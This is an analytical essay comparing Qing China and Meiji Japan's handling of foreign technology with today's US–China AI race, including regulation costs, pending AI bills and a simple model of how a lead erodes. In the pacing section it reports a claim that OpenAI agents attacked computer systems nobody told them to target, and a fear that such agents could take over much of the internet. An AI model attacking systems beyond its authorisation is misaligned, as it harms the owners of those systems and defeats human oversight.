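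In 1880 John Fryer, an Englishman who spent decades translating science books for the arsenal, rejected the idea that English would replace Chinese as a language of learning, but in 1895 he predicted that it would.

Elman is right that one lost war is poor evidence about thirty years of industrial work. Fung similarly argues that nobody takes Prussia's crushing defeat of France in 1870–71 as proof that France was the less modern society. But the reformers Ho Qi and Hu Liyuan were already complaining in the mid-1880s, a decade before the defeat, that Li cared too much about ships and too little about reforming the government. Jiangnan had also almost stopped building ships after 1876, a failure by the movement's own standards.

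Only two of the navy's failures, the wooden ships at Fuzhou and the lack of quick-firing guns at the Yalu, were plainly technological, and even the second was largely a matter of money and organisation. By 1892 the Jiangnan Arsenal had made ten quick-firing guns, and Armstrong, the British firm that built Japan's fastest cruiser, had been selling warships to China for years. In the months before the war, Chinese officials asked for quick-firing guns for the northern fleet but did not get them.

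No ban on foreign arms caused the other failures, and removing restrictions would not have corrected them. Poor training best explains the bad shooting on land. The evidence at sea is mixed, because Smith judged the early Chinese fire fairly effective. Command failures account for the absent fleets, the order that kept Ding to one side of the Yellow Sea, and the lack of a court-martial system for captains who fled. Corruption and underfunding account for the problems with the shells.

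### Resistance to reform as a kind of regulation

Defenders of the restriction view can reply that hostile officials and scholars had the same effect as a ban by keeping talented people away from modern weapons.

There is good evidence that such hostility did harm. Jamison finds that the civil examinations drew able candidates away from the military academies, and that students returning from America and Europe met suspicion. In the 1870s opponents resisted a special civil examination in mathematics. Smith adds that reform of military education was slow because it raised sensitive questions such as internal security and the balance between civil and military officials. These obstacles probably explain part of the shortage of trained officers.

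Calling this snobbery regulation stretches the word to cover any attitude that slows a technology down. No edict could have repealed the snobbery. The Qing government was also paying for the arsenals and ironclads, so it is a poor example of a regulator holding back its own arms industry.

Jamison explains that the conservatives thought the navy existed to defend China and its values, so they saw little sense in a navy that required the Chinese to abandon those values. Safety was not their concern, nor was it the motive for most of the Qing restrictions.

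The court was still refusing to allow railways in 1885, and this probably did hurt the navy. European shipyards were switching to steel in the 1880s, and Jiangnan stopped building warships in 1885. Imported steel was very expensive, and it was difficult to bring iron and coal from the inland provinces to make steel on the coast. Railways from the mines might have made Chinese steel cheap enough to keep Jiangnan building warships, although Li still ordered finished ones from Germany and Britain.

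## How Japan caught up after two centuries of seclusion

Japan restricted foreign contact more tightly than China for about two centuries before 1853, yet it defeated the Qing in 1895. If such restrictions were enough to cause lasting decline, Japan should have done at least as badly as China.

### The seclusion rules

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, closed the country in steps. English merchants left in 1623 because the trade did not pay, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish the next year. In 1635 it forbade Japanese people and ships to go abroad. It had already outlawed Christianity, and a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, in which many of the rebels were Christians, hardened its attitude. In 1639 it expelled the Portuguese. It then moved the Dutch to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and until the 1850s no other Europeans could legally trade with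 Japan. Chinese merchants had their own quarter in Nagasaki.

These rules were much stricter than the Canton system, under which Chinese merchants could still sail abroad. Nagasaki also received far fewer European ships than Guangzhou, usually one or two a year. Koyama and colleagues think the shogunate enforced seclusion easily because no strong foreign power challenged it before the 1850s.

Japan was far behind the West when seclusion ended, which fits the restriction view. Its income per head was slightly higher than China's but well below Europe's, according to estimates cited in Koyama's (2020) review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*. But seclusion may not be the reason. The economic historian Yuzuru Kumon attributes the low incomes to Japan's unusually equal distribution of farmland. Families with a little land could survive on very low wages, so the population could keep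 growing until incomes were low.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

According to a popular story, the Tokugawa also got rid of firearms. Japanese armies had used matchlocks in large numbers in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote that the Japanese then stopped using guns for more than 200 years. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) reports that he took this as proof that people can control technology. Supporters of gun control have repeated the story ever since, and at least one American opponent has also repeated it, presenting the removal of guns as the work of a dictatorship.

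Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns during its seclusion. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their evidence, including local gun counts. Villagers in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. One estimate puts the number in circulation at 150,000 to 200,000. Farmers used them mainly to kill or frighten the deer and boar that ate their crops. Villages kept registers and decided who could have a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

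Gun-making did stagnate, though. Gunsmiths needed official approval to sell guns, and output in Sakai, near Osaka, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year around 1700. A Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock in 1721, but Japanese soldiers kept using matchlocks. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy (2021), quotes a study by Alexander Astroth, who attributes the stagnation to the shogunate's deliberate policy rather than the long peace.

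An illegal trade in unregistered guns supports Astroth, since it suggests that villagers wanted more guns than licensed makers could supply. But farmers did not need better guns to scare boar, and warriors with no wars to fight hardly needed them either. The Qing army also kept its matchlocks, though no gun law restricted it, so a lack of dangerous enemies may have been enough to stop guns from improving in both countries.

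### The Meiji reforms

In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way, and by 1858 it had signed treaties much like China's. They took away Japan's right to set its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

The shogun's rivals called for expelling the foreigners, but learned from Western bombardments that they could not. After men from the Satsuma domain attacked British subjects in 1862, British ships bombarded its capital. In 1864 a fleet from four Western countries bombarded another domain, Choshu. Both domains bought Western arms, and in 1868 they joined two others, Saga and Tosa, to overthrow the shogunate in the name of the young Meiji emperor.

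Once in power, the new leaders dropped their hostility to foreigners and continued the shogunate's programme of Westernisation. In 1871 they abolished the 270 or so domains, each of which had its own army, and replaced them with prefectures under the central government. *Japan's Industrial Revolution*, a nippon.com article, calls this a form of coup. Over the next two years the government introduced a national currency, a land tax, public schooling and conscription. It also disarmed the samurai, the hereditary warriors, and converted their stipends into government bonds.

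### A model of two threatened countries

Koyama and colleagues built a model to explain how the same Western threat could lead a divided Japan to centralise and a centralised China to decentralise.

In the model, a country is a straight line with the same taxable income at every point. Invaders may threaten one end or both. A ruler chooses where to put his base and how much force to build there. Force weakens with distance from the base, and each extra unit costs more than the last. The ruler's government falls if he leaves too long a stretch unprotected, because the people there revolt, or if defence costs more than he collects in taxes.

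Take a small country of two provinces and a large one of eighteen, the lengths that Koyama and colleagues use for Japan and China. The other numbers here are simpler than theirs. Each province pays 10 in tax. Holding a threatened frontier takes a force of 5, and force loses 5 with every province between it and the base. A ruler who builds a force of *M* pays:

8 + *M*²/10

| Country | Threatened ends | Rulers | Tax per ruler | Force each ruler needs | Cost | Left over per ruler |
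|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Small | Both | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Small | Both | 1 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Large | One | 1 | 180 | 5 | 10.5 | 169.5 |
| Large | Both | 1 | 180 | 50 | 258 | −78 |
| Large | Both | 2 | 90 | 5 | 10.5 | 79.5 |

In the small country, two rulers can survive in peacetime but go bankrupt once threats appear, so the country has to unite. In the large country, a single ruler can easily handle one threat by basing himself at that frontier, much as the Ming and Qing governed from Beijing, near the steppe. If there are threats at both ends, he has to base himself in the middle, nine provinces from each, and needs a force of 5 + (9 × 5) = 50, which he cannot afford. Two rulers with one frontier each can easily defend themselves.

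Reform requires some government power in every province, because officials have to survey land, suppress bandits and overrule people who lose from the changes. The small country's single ruler already has that power, with a force of 10 at the centre and 5 at each end, so any gain from reform is worth having. Each ruler in the large country has a force of 5 at his frontier, which falls to zero one province inland. To reach all nine of his provinces, he must move his base four provinces inland and build a force of just over 25, which raises his costs from 10.5 to about 70.5. Reform is worthwhile only if it adds more than 60 to his income of 90, so an official will support it if he expects it to triple incomes but oppose it if he expects it to raise them by half.

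The model broadly fits the late Qing, since the dynasty was threatened by sea and land, ceded power to provincial governors, and saw its officials argue over reform for decades. In Japan, by contrast, the shogunate and its enemies both wanted a stronger central government and fought over who would run it. Koyama and colleagues add that very small countries cannot pay for their defence however they are organised, which may be why Korea and Vietnam lost their independence.

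The result depends heavily on the assumption that each ruler has only one base. A real emperor could station armies at both ends of the country, although he would have to trust distant generals. The model also assumes that power fades with distance at a fixed rate. Telegraphs and railways lowered that rate, so an emperor who built them early might have escaped the trap.

### Railways and revolts

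Japan opened its first railway, between Tokyo and Yokohama, in 1872. Just before its war with China, it had more than 3,000 kilometres of line, while China had a few hundred. Hao, in *Prewar Railway Statistics*, warns that the early Chinese records are scattered and incomplete, but corrections are unlikely to close so large a gap. Shortly before the war, the Japanese lines reached Hiroshima, which became the main port for sending troops to the front. Trains could run there directly from the northern tip of the main island.

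Japan's government shared the Qing court's fear of foreign control over railways, but dealt with it by keeping the lines in Japanese hands and hiring foreigners to run them. A British manager drew up the early timetables. In 1893 a government workshop in Kobe finished its first locomotive under a British superintendent, using some imported parts. *Railways, space and imperialism* (Lee, 2004) concludes that railways strengthened the Japanese state and never served British imperialism, although the technology was British.

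Ordinary people in Japan did not welcome reform any more than people in China did. In 1873–74 peasants rose against the land tax, conscription and the new schools. In three prefectures, rumours spread that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it along the telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. Some of the uprisings of the 1870s involved as many as 100,000 farmers. The government suppressed them by force and often executed the leaders, and in 1877 its conscript army defeated a major samurai revolt in Satsuma.

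The Meiji government also made concessions. It cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's value in 1877, and in 1880 it reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three because farmers needed their children's labour.

The Qing court more often gave way or looked for someone to blame. In 1870 it sent Zeng Guofan, who had led the defeat of the Taiping rebels, to investigate a massacre of Christians in Tianjin, then failed to support him when conservatives called him a traitor. Robert Hart, the British head of China's customs service, wrote that the court's policy was "not to guide but to follow events". The contrast with Japan suggests that popular hostility to new technology mattered less than a government's ability to overrule it.

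### Reformers, schools and markets

In *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, the economic-history blogger pseudoerasmus doubts that government strength was the main difference. The Qing survived the Taiping war and several other rebellions, while the shogunate, which had taxed its lands far more heavily, collapsed within a decade of opening the country. He adds that the lower Yangzi grew about as fast as Japan between 1911 and 1937, under weak governments. He thinks Japan's advantage was that more of its elite wanted radical change. Many of the reformers came from outlying domains that had lost to the Tokugawa in 1600 but had kept their autonomy and still resented the defeat.

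The Taiping war is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because provincial armies won it, as one would expect in a large country under attack. But he is right that a centralised Japan would have had fewer places for an opposition to grow. In *Ideology and economic change*, Ma and Rubin (2024) argue more generally that centralised governments are slower to abandon their official beliefs, and that the Qing did so only when they could not explain away Japan's victory. Japan was also easier for China to copy than Europe, because it was culturally closer and had already found out which Western practices mattered. These accounts explain where reformers came from, but the model of Koyama and colleagues better explains why they could impose their plans on a whole country.

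Japan also emerged from seclusion better prepared to catch up than the word "seclusion" suggests. Scholars of "Dutch learning" read European books that came through Nagasaki, and in 1774 a group of them published a translation of a Dutch work on anatomy. Literacy was high for the time, towns were large, and many villagers made goods for sale. Vries accepts that these advantages mattered but argues that the old system of domains would never have produced modern growth. He attributes that growth to the Meiji state, which set out to develop the economy because it feared that Japan would otherwise lose its independence.

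Koyama agrees with most of this but objects that wanting development was not rare, since Li Hongzhang wanted it too. Japan's reformers, unlike Li, could defeat or buy off the people who profited from the old order.

### Whether opening the ports was enough

Japan had to drop its restrictions to recover, which partly supports the restriction view. Nobody could have built railways or a steam navy under the rules of 1635. But open ports cannot explain why Japan did better than China, because the treaties opened China's ports sixteen years before Japan's, on similar terms. The restrictions China kept, such as its refusal of railways and its bar on foreign factories, explain some of the difference.

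Japan was slow to industrialise after it opened to trade. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) finds that 80% of Japanese exports were still raw or unprocessed goods in 1883, twenty-five years after the country moved to free trade. Output per head had grown by only 0.6% a year since 1870. The manufactured share of exports then tripled between 1883 and 1896.

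One explanation for how Japan caught up is that its businessmen could finally read about how the machines worked. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had no words for much of the new technology, so private translators could not get started. The government paid for technical dictionaries and then for translations, and 74% of the translators were its employees. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

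To test this, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's manuals matched that of British patents. Textile manuals matched closely and charcoal manuals did not, so textile makers had more to gain from British inventions. Japanese industries with a closer match grew faster, but only after the books appeared. An industry one standard deviation above average on this measure had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher. Other poor countries, which had no such books, showed no similar pattern on average.

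Other things changed in Japan in the 1880s, including the opening of a central bank, so the translations may not be the only cause. But a central bank would not obviously favour the industries closest to British patents. The finding is evidence against the view that a government only has to remove restrictions, because Japan had free trade for a generation before a costly public translation programme enabled it to benefit. The Jiangnan Arsenal's translations were a similar project on a much smaller scale.

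### Restrictions that a country can reverse

Japan shows that a country which shuts out foreign technology can recover. About forty years after Perry arrived, it had a modern navy and a growing textile industry. It could do this because the machines were for sale, foreign engineers would work for wages, and no great power tried to conquer it in the meantime. China's defeat in 1842 had also given Japanese leaders eleven years' warning before Perry arrived.

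Recovery was still slow and expensive. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. Korea, which had also kept Westerners out, fared much worse. Japan forced it to open in 1876 and made it a colony in 1910.

The claim that restriction causes decline therefore holds only if the restricting country cannot catch up before a rival does it permanent harm. Whether it can catch up depends on how quickly the leading country is moving, whether that country will sell or teach what it knows, and whether the follower's government can carry out a crash programme. A country that meets these conditions can recover from a mistaken restriction after some lost decades, but the same restriction may ruin a country that does not meet them.

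## What safety rules cost in the AI competition today

The United States leads in AI, and whether it can adopt safety rules and keep that lead depends on how much the rules would slow its companies and how quickly Chinese companies would catch up. The best evidence on how much rules slow companies comes from other industries.

### Rules that reduced innovation

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French firms in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). Once a French firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and meet other duties. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms that do so dips just below 50 employees. A successful invention makes a firm grow, so a firm with 48 employees gains less from inventing if growth brings new costs.

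Aghion and his co-authors estimate that the French rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5–6%. Most of the loss is in small improvements. The rules do little to deter major inventions, because an invention good enough to take a firm far past 50 employees is worth making anyway.

Studies of the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, found larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. After the law began to apply, about a third disappeared and launches of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that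 websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, which left the supplier market more concentrated. This fits Marc Andreessen's complaint that rules end up helping large companies.

These studies are good evidence that regulation usually slows innovation somewhat. They are weaker evidence about AI safety rules, because the French duties and the data law apply to enormous numbers of ordinary firms, many of which cannot spare a lawyer, while the AI safety rules now under discussion in Washington mostly apply to a few very rich developers. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small developer might stay small to avoid the heavier duties, as French firms do, but the American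 lead does not depend on such companies.

### Why Europe is behind

Opponents of regulation often point to Europe, which has the strictest digital rules among rich economies and few leading AI models. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

The data law may have contributed, since AI developers need data and the law made it more expensive in Europe. The EU's AI Act cannot have contributed much, because it came into force only in August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later.

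Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, listed other causes in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The EU attracted about 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. A start-up that wanted to expand had to deal with 27 sets of national rules. Draghi also blamed regulation, but much of his complaint was that each country applied the rules differently.

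Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, four years before the data law took effect. No British company could outbid Google or supply as much computing power.

California offers some evidence against the view that rules are the main cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, although the state has had its own privacy law since 2020 and passed an AI safety law in 2025. Both laws are lighter than their European counterparts, so the comparison does not prove that European rules are harmless. It does suggest that a place with enough money, talent and computing power can lead while regulating more than its neighbours.

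### The price of testing a model

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of the American AI safety proposals of 2025. It looks mainly at California's law and a similar New York bill, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and report any that can to the government.

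Two non-profits already did such tests, METR on about $5 million a year and Apollo Research on about $15 million. Alexander supposed a large company might spend $25 million, or 0.1% of the $25 billion or more he expected OpenAI's next big model to cost. People in AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real figure nearer 1%. He added another 1% for the rules campaigners would probably ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

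He estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Raising American costs by 2% would cut the compute advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

That can be turned into time by assuming that each equal multiple of compute is worth the same number of months. A tenfold advantage is then worth 12 to 24 months, and the loss from a 2% cost is log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of that:

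0.0086 × 365 days ≈ 3 days
0.0086 × 730 days ≈ 6 days

If Alexander's estimate is five times too low and the rules add 10%, the American lead shrinks by 15 to 30 days. By comparison, he cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage to about 2 times. On the same assumption, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

Alexander sympathises with the safety movement, and his figures are rough. They cover only money and minor delays, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a rule that makes companies stop training for three months. He accepts that other AI rules could do serious damage, and gives the example of a 2024 Colorado law that would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such a law slows the spread of AI through the economy, and he thinks China hopes to win by putting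 slightly weaker models to use faster.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation because companies invest more when they know what the law requires. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

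The review is better evidence than the car companies, because the companies also received large subsidies. Unlike pollution rules, which create customers for clean cars, AI testing rules do not create customers for AI. Abiri also says that investment flows towards regulated markets. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Index's finding that American AI companies raised $109 billion from private investors in 2024, far more than European ones. His weaker claim, that the drag from well-designed rules is small, is more plausible and is enough for his argument.

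### China's own rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete an assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. They must also file their algorithms with the authorities. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

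The process has delayed public releases. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when the government approved the first group of services. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones under these rules, which refutes the strongest claim, that regulation guarantees that a country will fall behind. The evidence against the modest version is weaker. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, and many of the questions test for political content, which costs little to filter compared with training a model. The rules also do not apply to research or to models used only internally, so companies can keep training the next model while they wait for permission to release the last one. China's experience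 therefore provides little evidence about the effects of limits on training.

### The gap at the end of 2026

How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the test. Abiri cited figures from early 2025 showing that the gap had fallen from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concluded that a lead won by speed disappears within months. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10–15% over the following year or so, then 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

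Within two months, Qi Ruifeng (2026) reported a very different picture in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). In the latest scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

| Date | Source of the figure | Chinese shortfall |
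|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Abiri | 2% |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | ChinaTechNews | 10–15% on average |
| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | 3% |
| December 2026 | Qi | 28% |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be read as a single trend. Artificial Analysis changed its own test in late October, adding real software projects, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. A harder test may reveal a large gap between models that score almost the same on an easy one, and private questions give less credit to a model that has seen similar questions in training. Qi thinks the new test is fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can work alone for a long time on a difficult task.

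Estimates in months are more useful for judging the effect of a delay. In April 2026 the China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models lagged by several months or more. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. About six months is a reasonable working figure for the American lead, though American companies also have unreleased models that public tests don't cover.

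### What sets the gap

Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that energy, talent and compute decide who leads in AI. China is investing heavily in all three and lags meaningfully only in compute, because it cannot yet make enough advanced chips. It may be ahead in energy, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

Money is also a constraint. Chan notes that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

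Anthropic credits the American lead in compute to innovation by the United States and its allies and to the export controls that protect it. Anthropic benefits from those controls, but the evidence Alexander cites also suggests that they matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known about it.

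Until recently Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the United States closed much of this route on 19 November by requiring a licence for data centres that use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reported that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this rented computing power entirely.

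Distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers keep up. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters quoted one American official who considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

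China has had stricter release rules than the United States, but none of these explanations includes safety rules as a cause of its lag or a lack of regulation as a cause of the American lead. Safety rules could still matter in the future, particularly if they come to require much more than testing.

### Testing duties and limits on pace

American AI safety proposals now range from publishing documents to slowing research. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on a light measure, that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should write and publish safety plans. The federal government had opposed even state laws of this kind because it feared they would discourage AI development.

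*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious bills that were before Congress by December 2026, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests | Control over release | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No |
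| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model comes out | No |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would mostly formalise what the Trump administration already does, according to Hashim and colleagues. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. American policy is therefore already stricter than Trump's speeches about AI suggest.

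*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model among the measures in the SAFE AI Act. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which could burden companies more than a rule on releases would, because they use their newest models to build the next ones. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or how much compute and other resources it puts into developing them. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, perhaps three times as long as a lead in AI lasts.

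Dario Amodei argued for limiting the pace of AI development in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that limits were needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He called for evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach an agreement with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

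In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for a law. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The alternative is a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei prefers the conditional block because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Under that rule, a company that did its safety work early might lose little time.

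Anthropic has adopted small versions of these limits. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

Amodei has an interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a common speed limit tends to keep competitors in the same order. But support for such limits extends beyond the leading company. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

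OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

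Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but objected to perplexity as a measure because companies could game it and it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. That can make a model much better at software or science without making it better at predicting text.

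A limit that companies can get around would matter for competition as well as safety, because it would slow honest companies down and barely affect the others. Testing requirements are easier to apply fairly, because a regulator can check whether a company has run a test without having to measure an AI's intelligence.

### When a lead survives a delay

A simple model shows how such rules might affect the American lead. One month of progress is what the leader would achieve in a month without any rules. The rival makes progress by doing its own research, which depends on its compute, money and talent, and by learning from the leader through distillation, published papers and staff hired from it. The further behind the rival is, the more it has left to learn from the leader.

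Suppose the rival's own work is worth 0.4 months of progress a month, and each month it also closes a tenth of the gap by learning from the leader. These numbers are invented, chosen to give a six-month lead. At a gap of six months, the rival gains 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 month of progress a month, the same as the leader, and the gap stays where it is. In general the lead settles at:

(leader's pace − rival's own pace) ÷ share of the gap closed each month

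With no rules, that is (1 − 0.4) ÷ 0.1 = 6.

Testing duties that slow the leader by 2% reduce its pace to 0.98. The effect of a waiting period is harder to estimate. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so this estimate assumes that a company works at half speed while it waits. That is pessimistic, since the company could still use its older models. If it produces three new models a year, a 14-day wait for each means 42 days at half speed, or 21 days lost, and its pace falls to 0.94. A 90-day wait means 135 days lost and a pace of 0.63.

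| Case | Leader's pace | Rival's own pace | Gap closed each month | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1.00 | 0.4 | 10% | 6.0 months |
| Testing duties | 0.98 | 0.4 | 10% | 5.8 months |
| 14-day wait | 0.94 | 0.4 | 10% | 5.4 months |
| 90-day wait | 0.63 | 0.4 | 10% | 2.3 months |
| Limit that halves the leader's pace | 0.50 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.0 month |
| 90-day wait, with half as much learning from the leader | 0.63 | 0.4 | 5% | 4.6 months |
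| No rules, but the rival can buy many more chips | 1.00 | 0.8 | 10% | 2.0 months |
| 90-day wait, and the rival can buy many more chips | 0.63 | 0.8 | 10% | None |

A leader slowed by safety rules stays ahead as long as it still moves faster than its rival could alone. Testing requirements barely affect the lead. A long waiting period that applies only to the leader gradually erases most of it, with about 70% of the loss in the first year. The rival overtakes if it can move faster than the slowed leader without the leader's help.

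A single delay does less harm. If the leader stops completely for six weeks, its lead falls from 6 months to about 4.5. The rival then has less to copy and slows down, so the lead recovers to about 5.6 months within a year. This also limits how much a follower gains from the leader's caution, since a company that depends on distilling American models has nothing new to distill while those models aren't improving.

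Measures against the rival can make up for some of the delay. In the table, halving what the rival learns from the leader restores more than half of the lead lost to the 90-day wait. Amodei uses the same reasoning to answer the objection about China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. An agreement with China would also work. If both countries cut their pace by half, the lead settles at three months of progress, which would take the rival six calendar months to cover at the new speed.

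The model assumes that each country progresses at a constant pace. But AI is already speeding up AI research, and further acceleration is the possibility that worries both sides most. If each country's research doubled in speed on reaching a certain level of capability, a leader six months ahead would have about six months alone at the higher speed, and could gain roughly six extra months of progress before the rival reached that level. A leader whose lead had shrunk to 2.3 months would gain only about two. A delay just before that point would therefore set the leader back most, which is the best argument against a long wait that binds only one country. But those are also the months when Amodei thinks companies most need time to make their models safe.

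## Which causes of Qing decline could apply to frontier AI

A country could lose its lead in AI because safety rules slow it down, but most explanations of the Qing decline describe failures that could also happen without such rules. Some of these failures have counterparts in the United States today.

### A government that cannot test what it regulates

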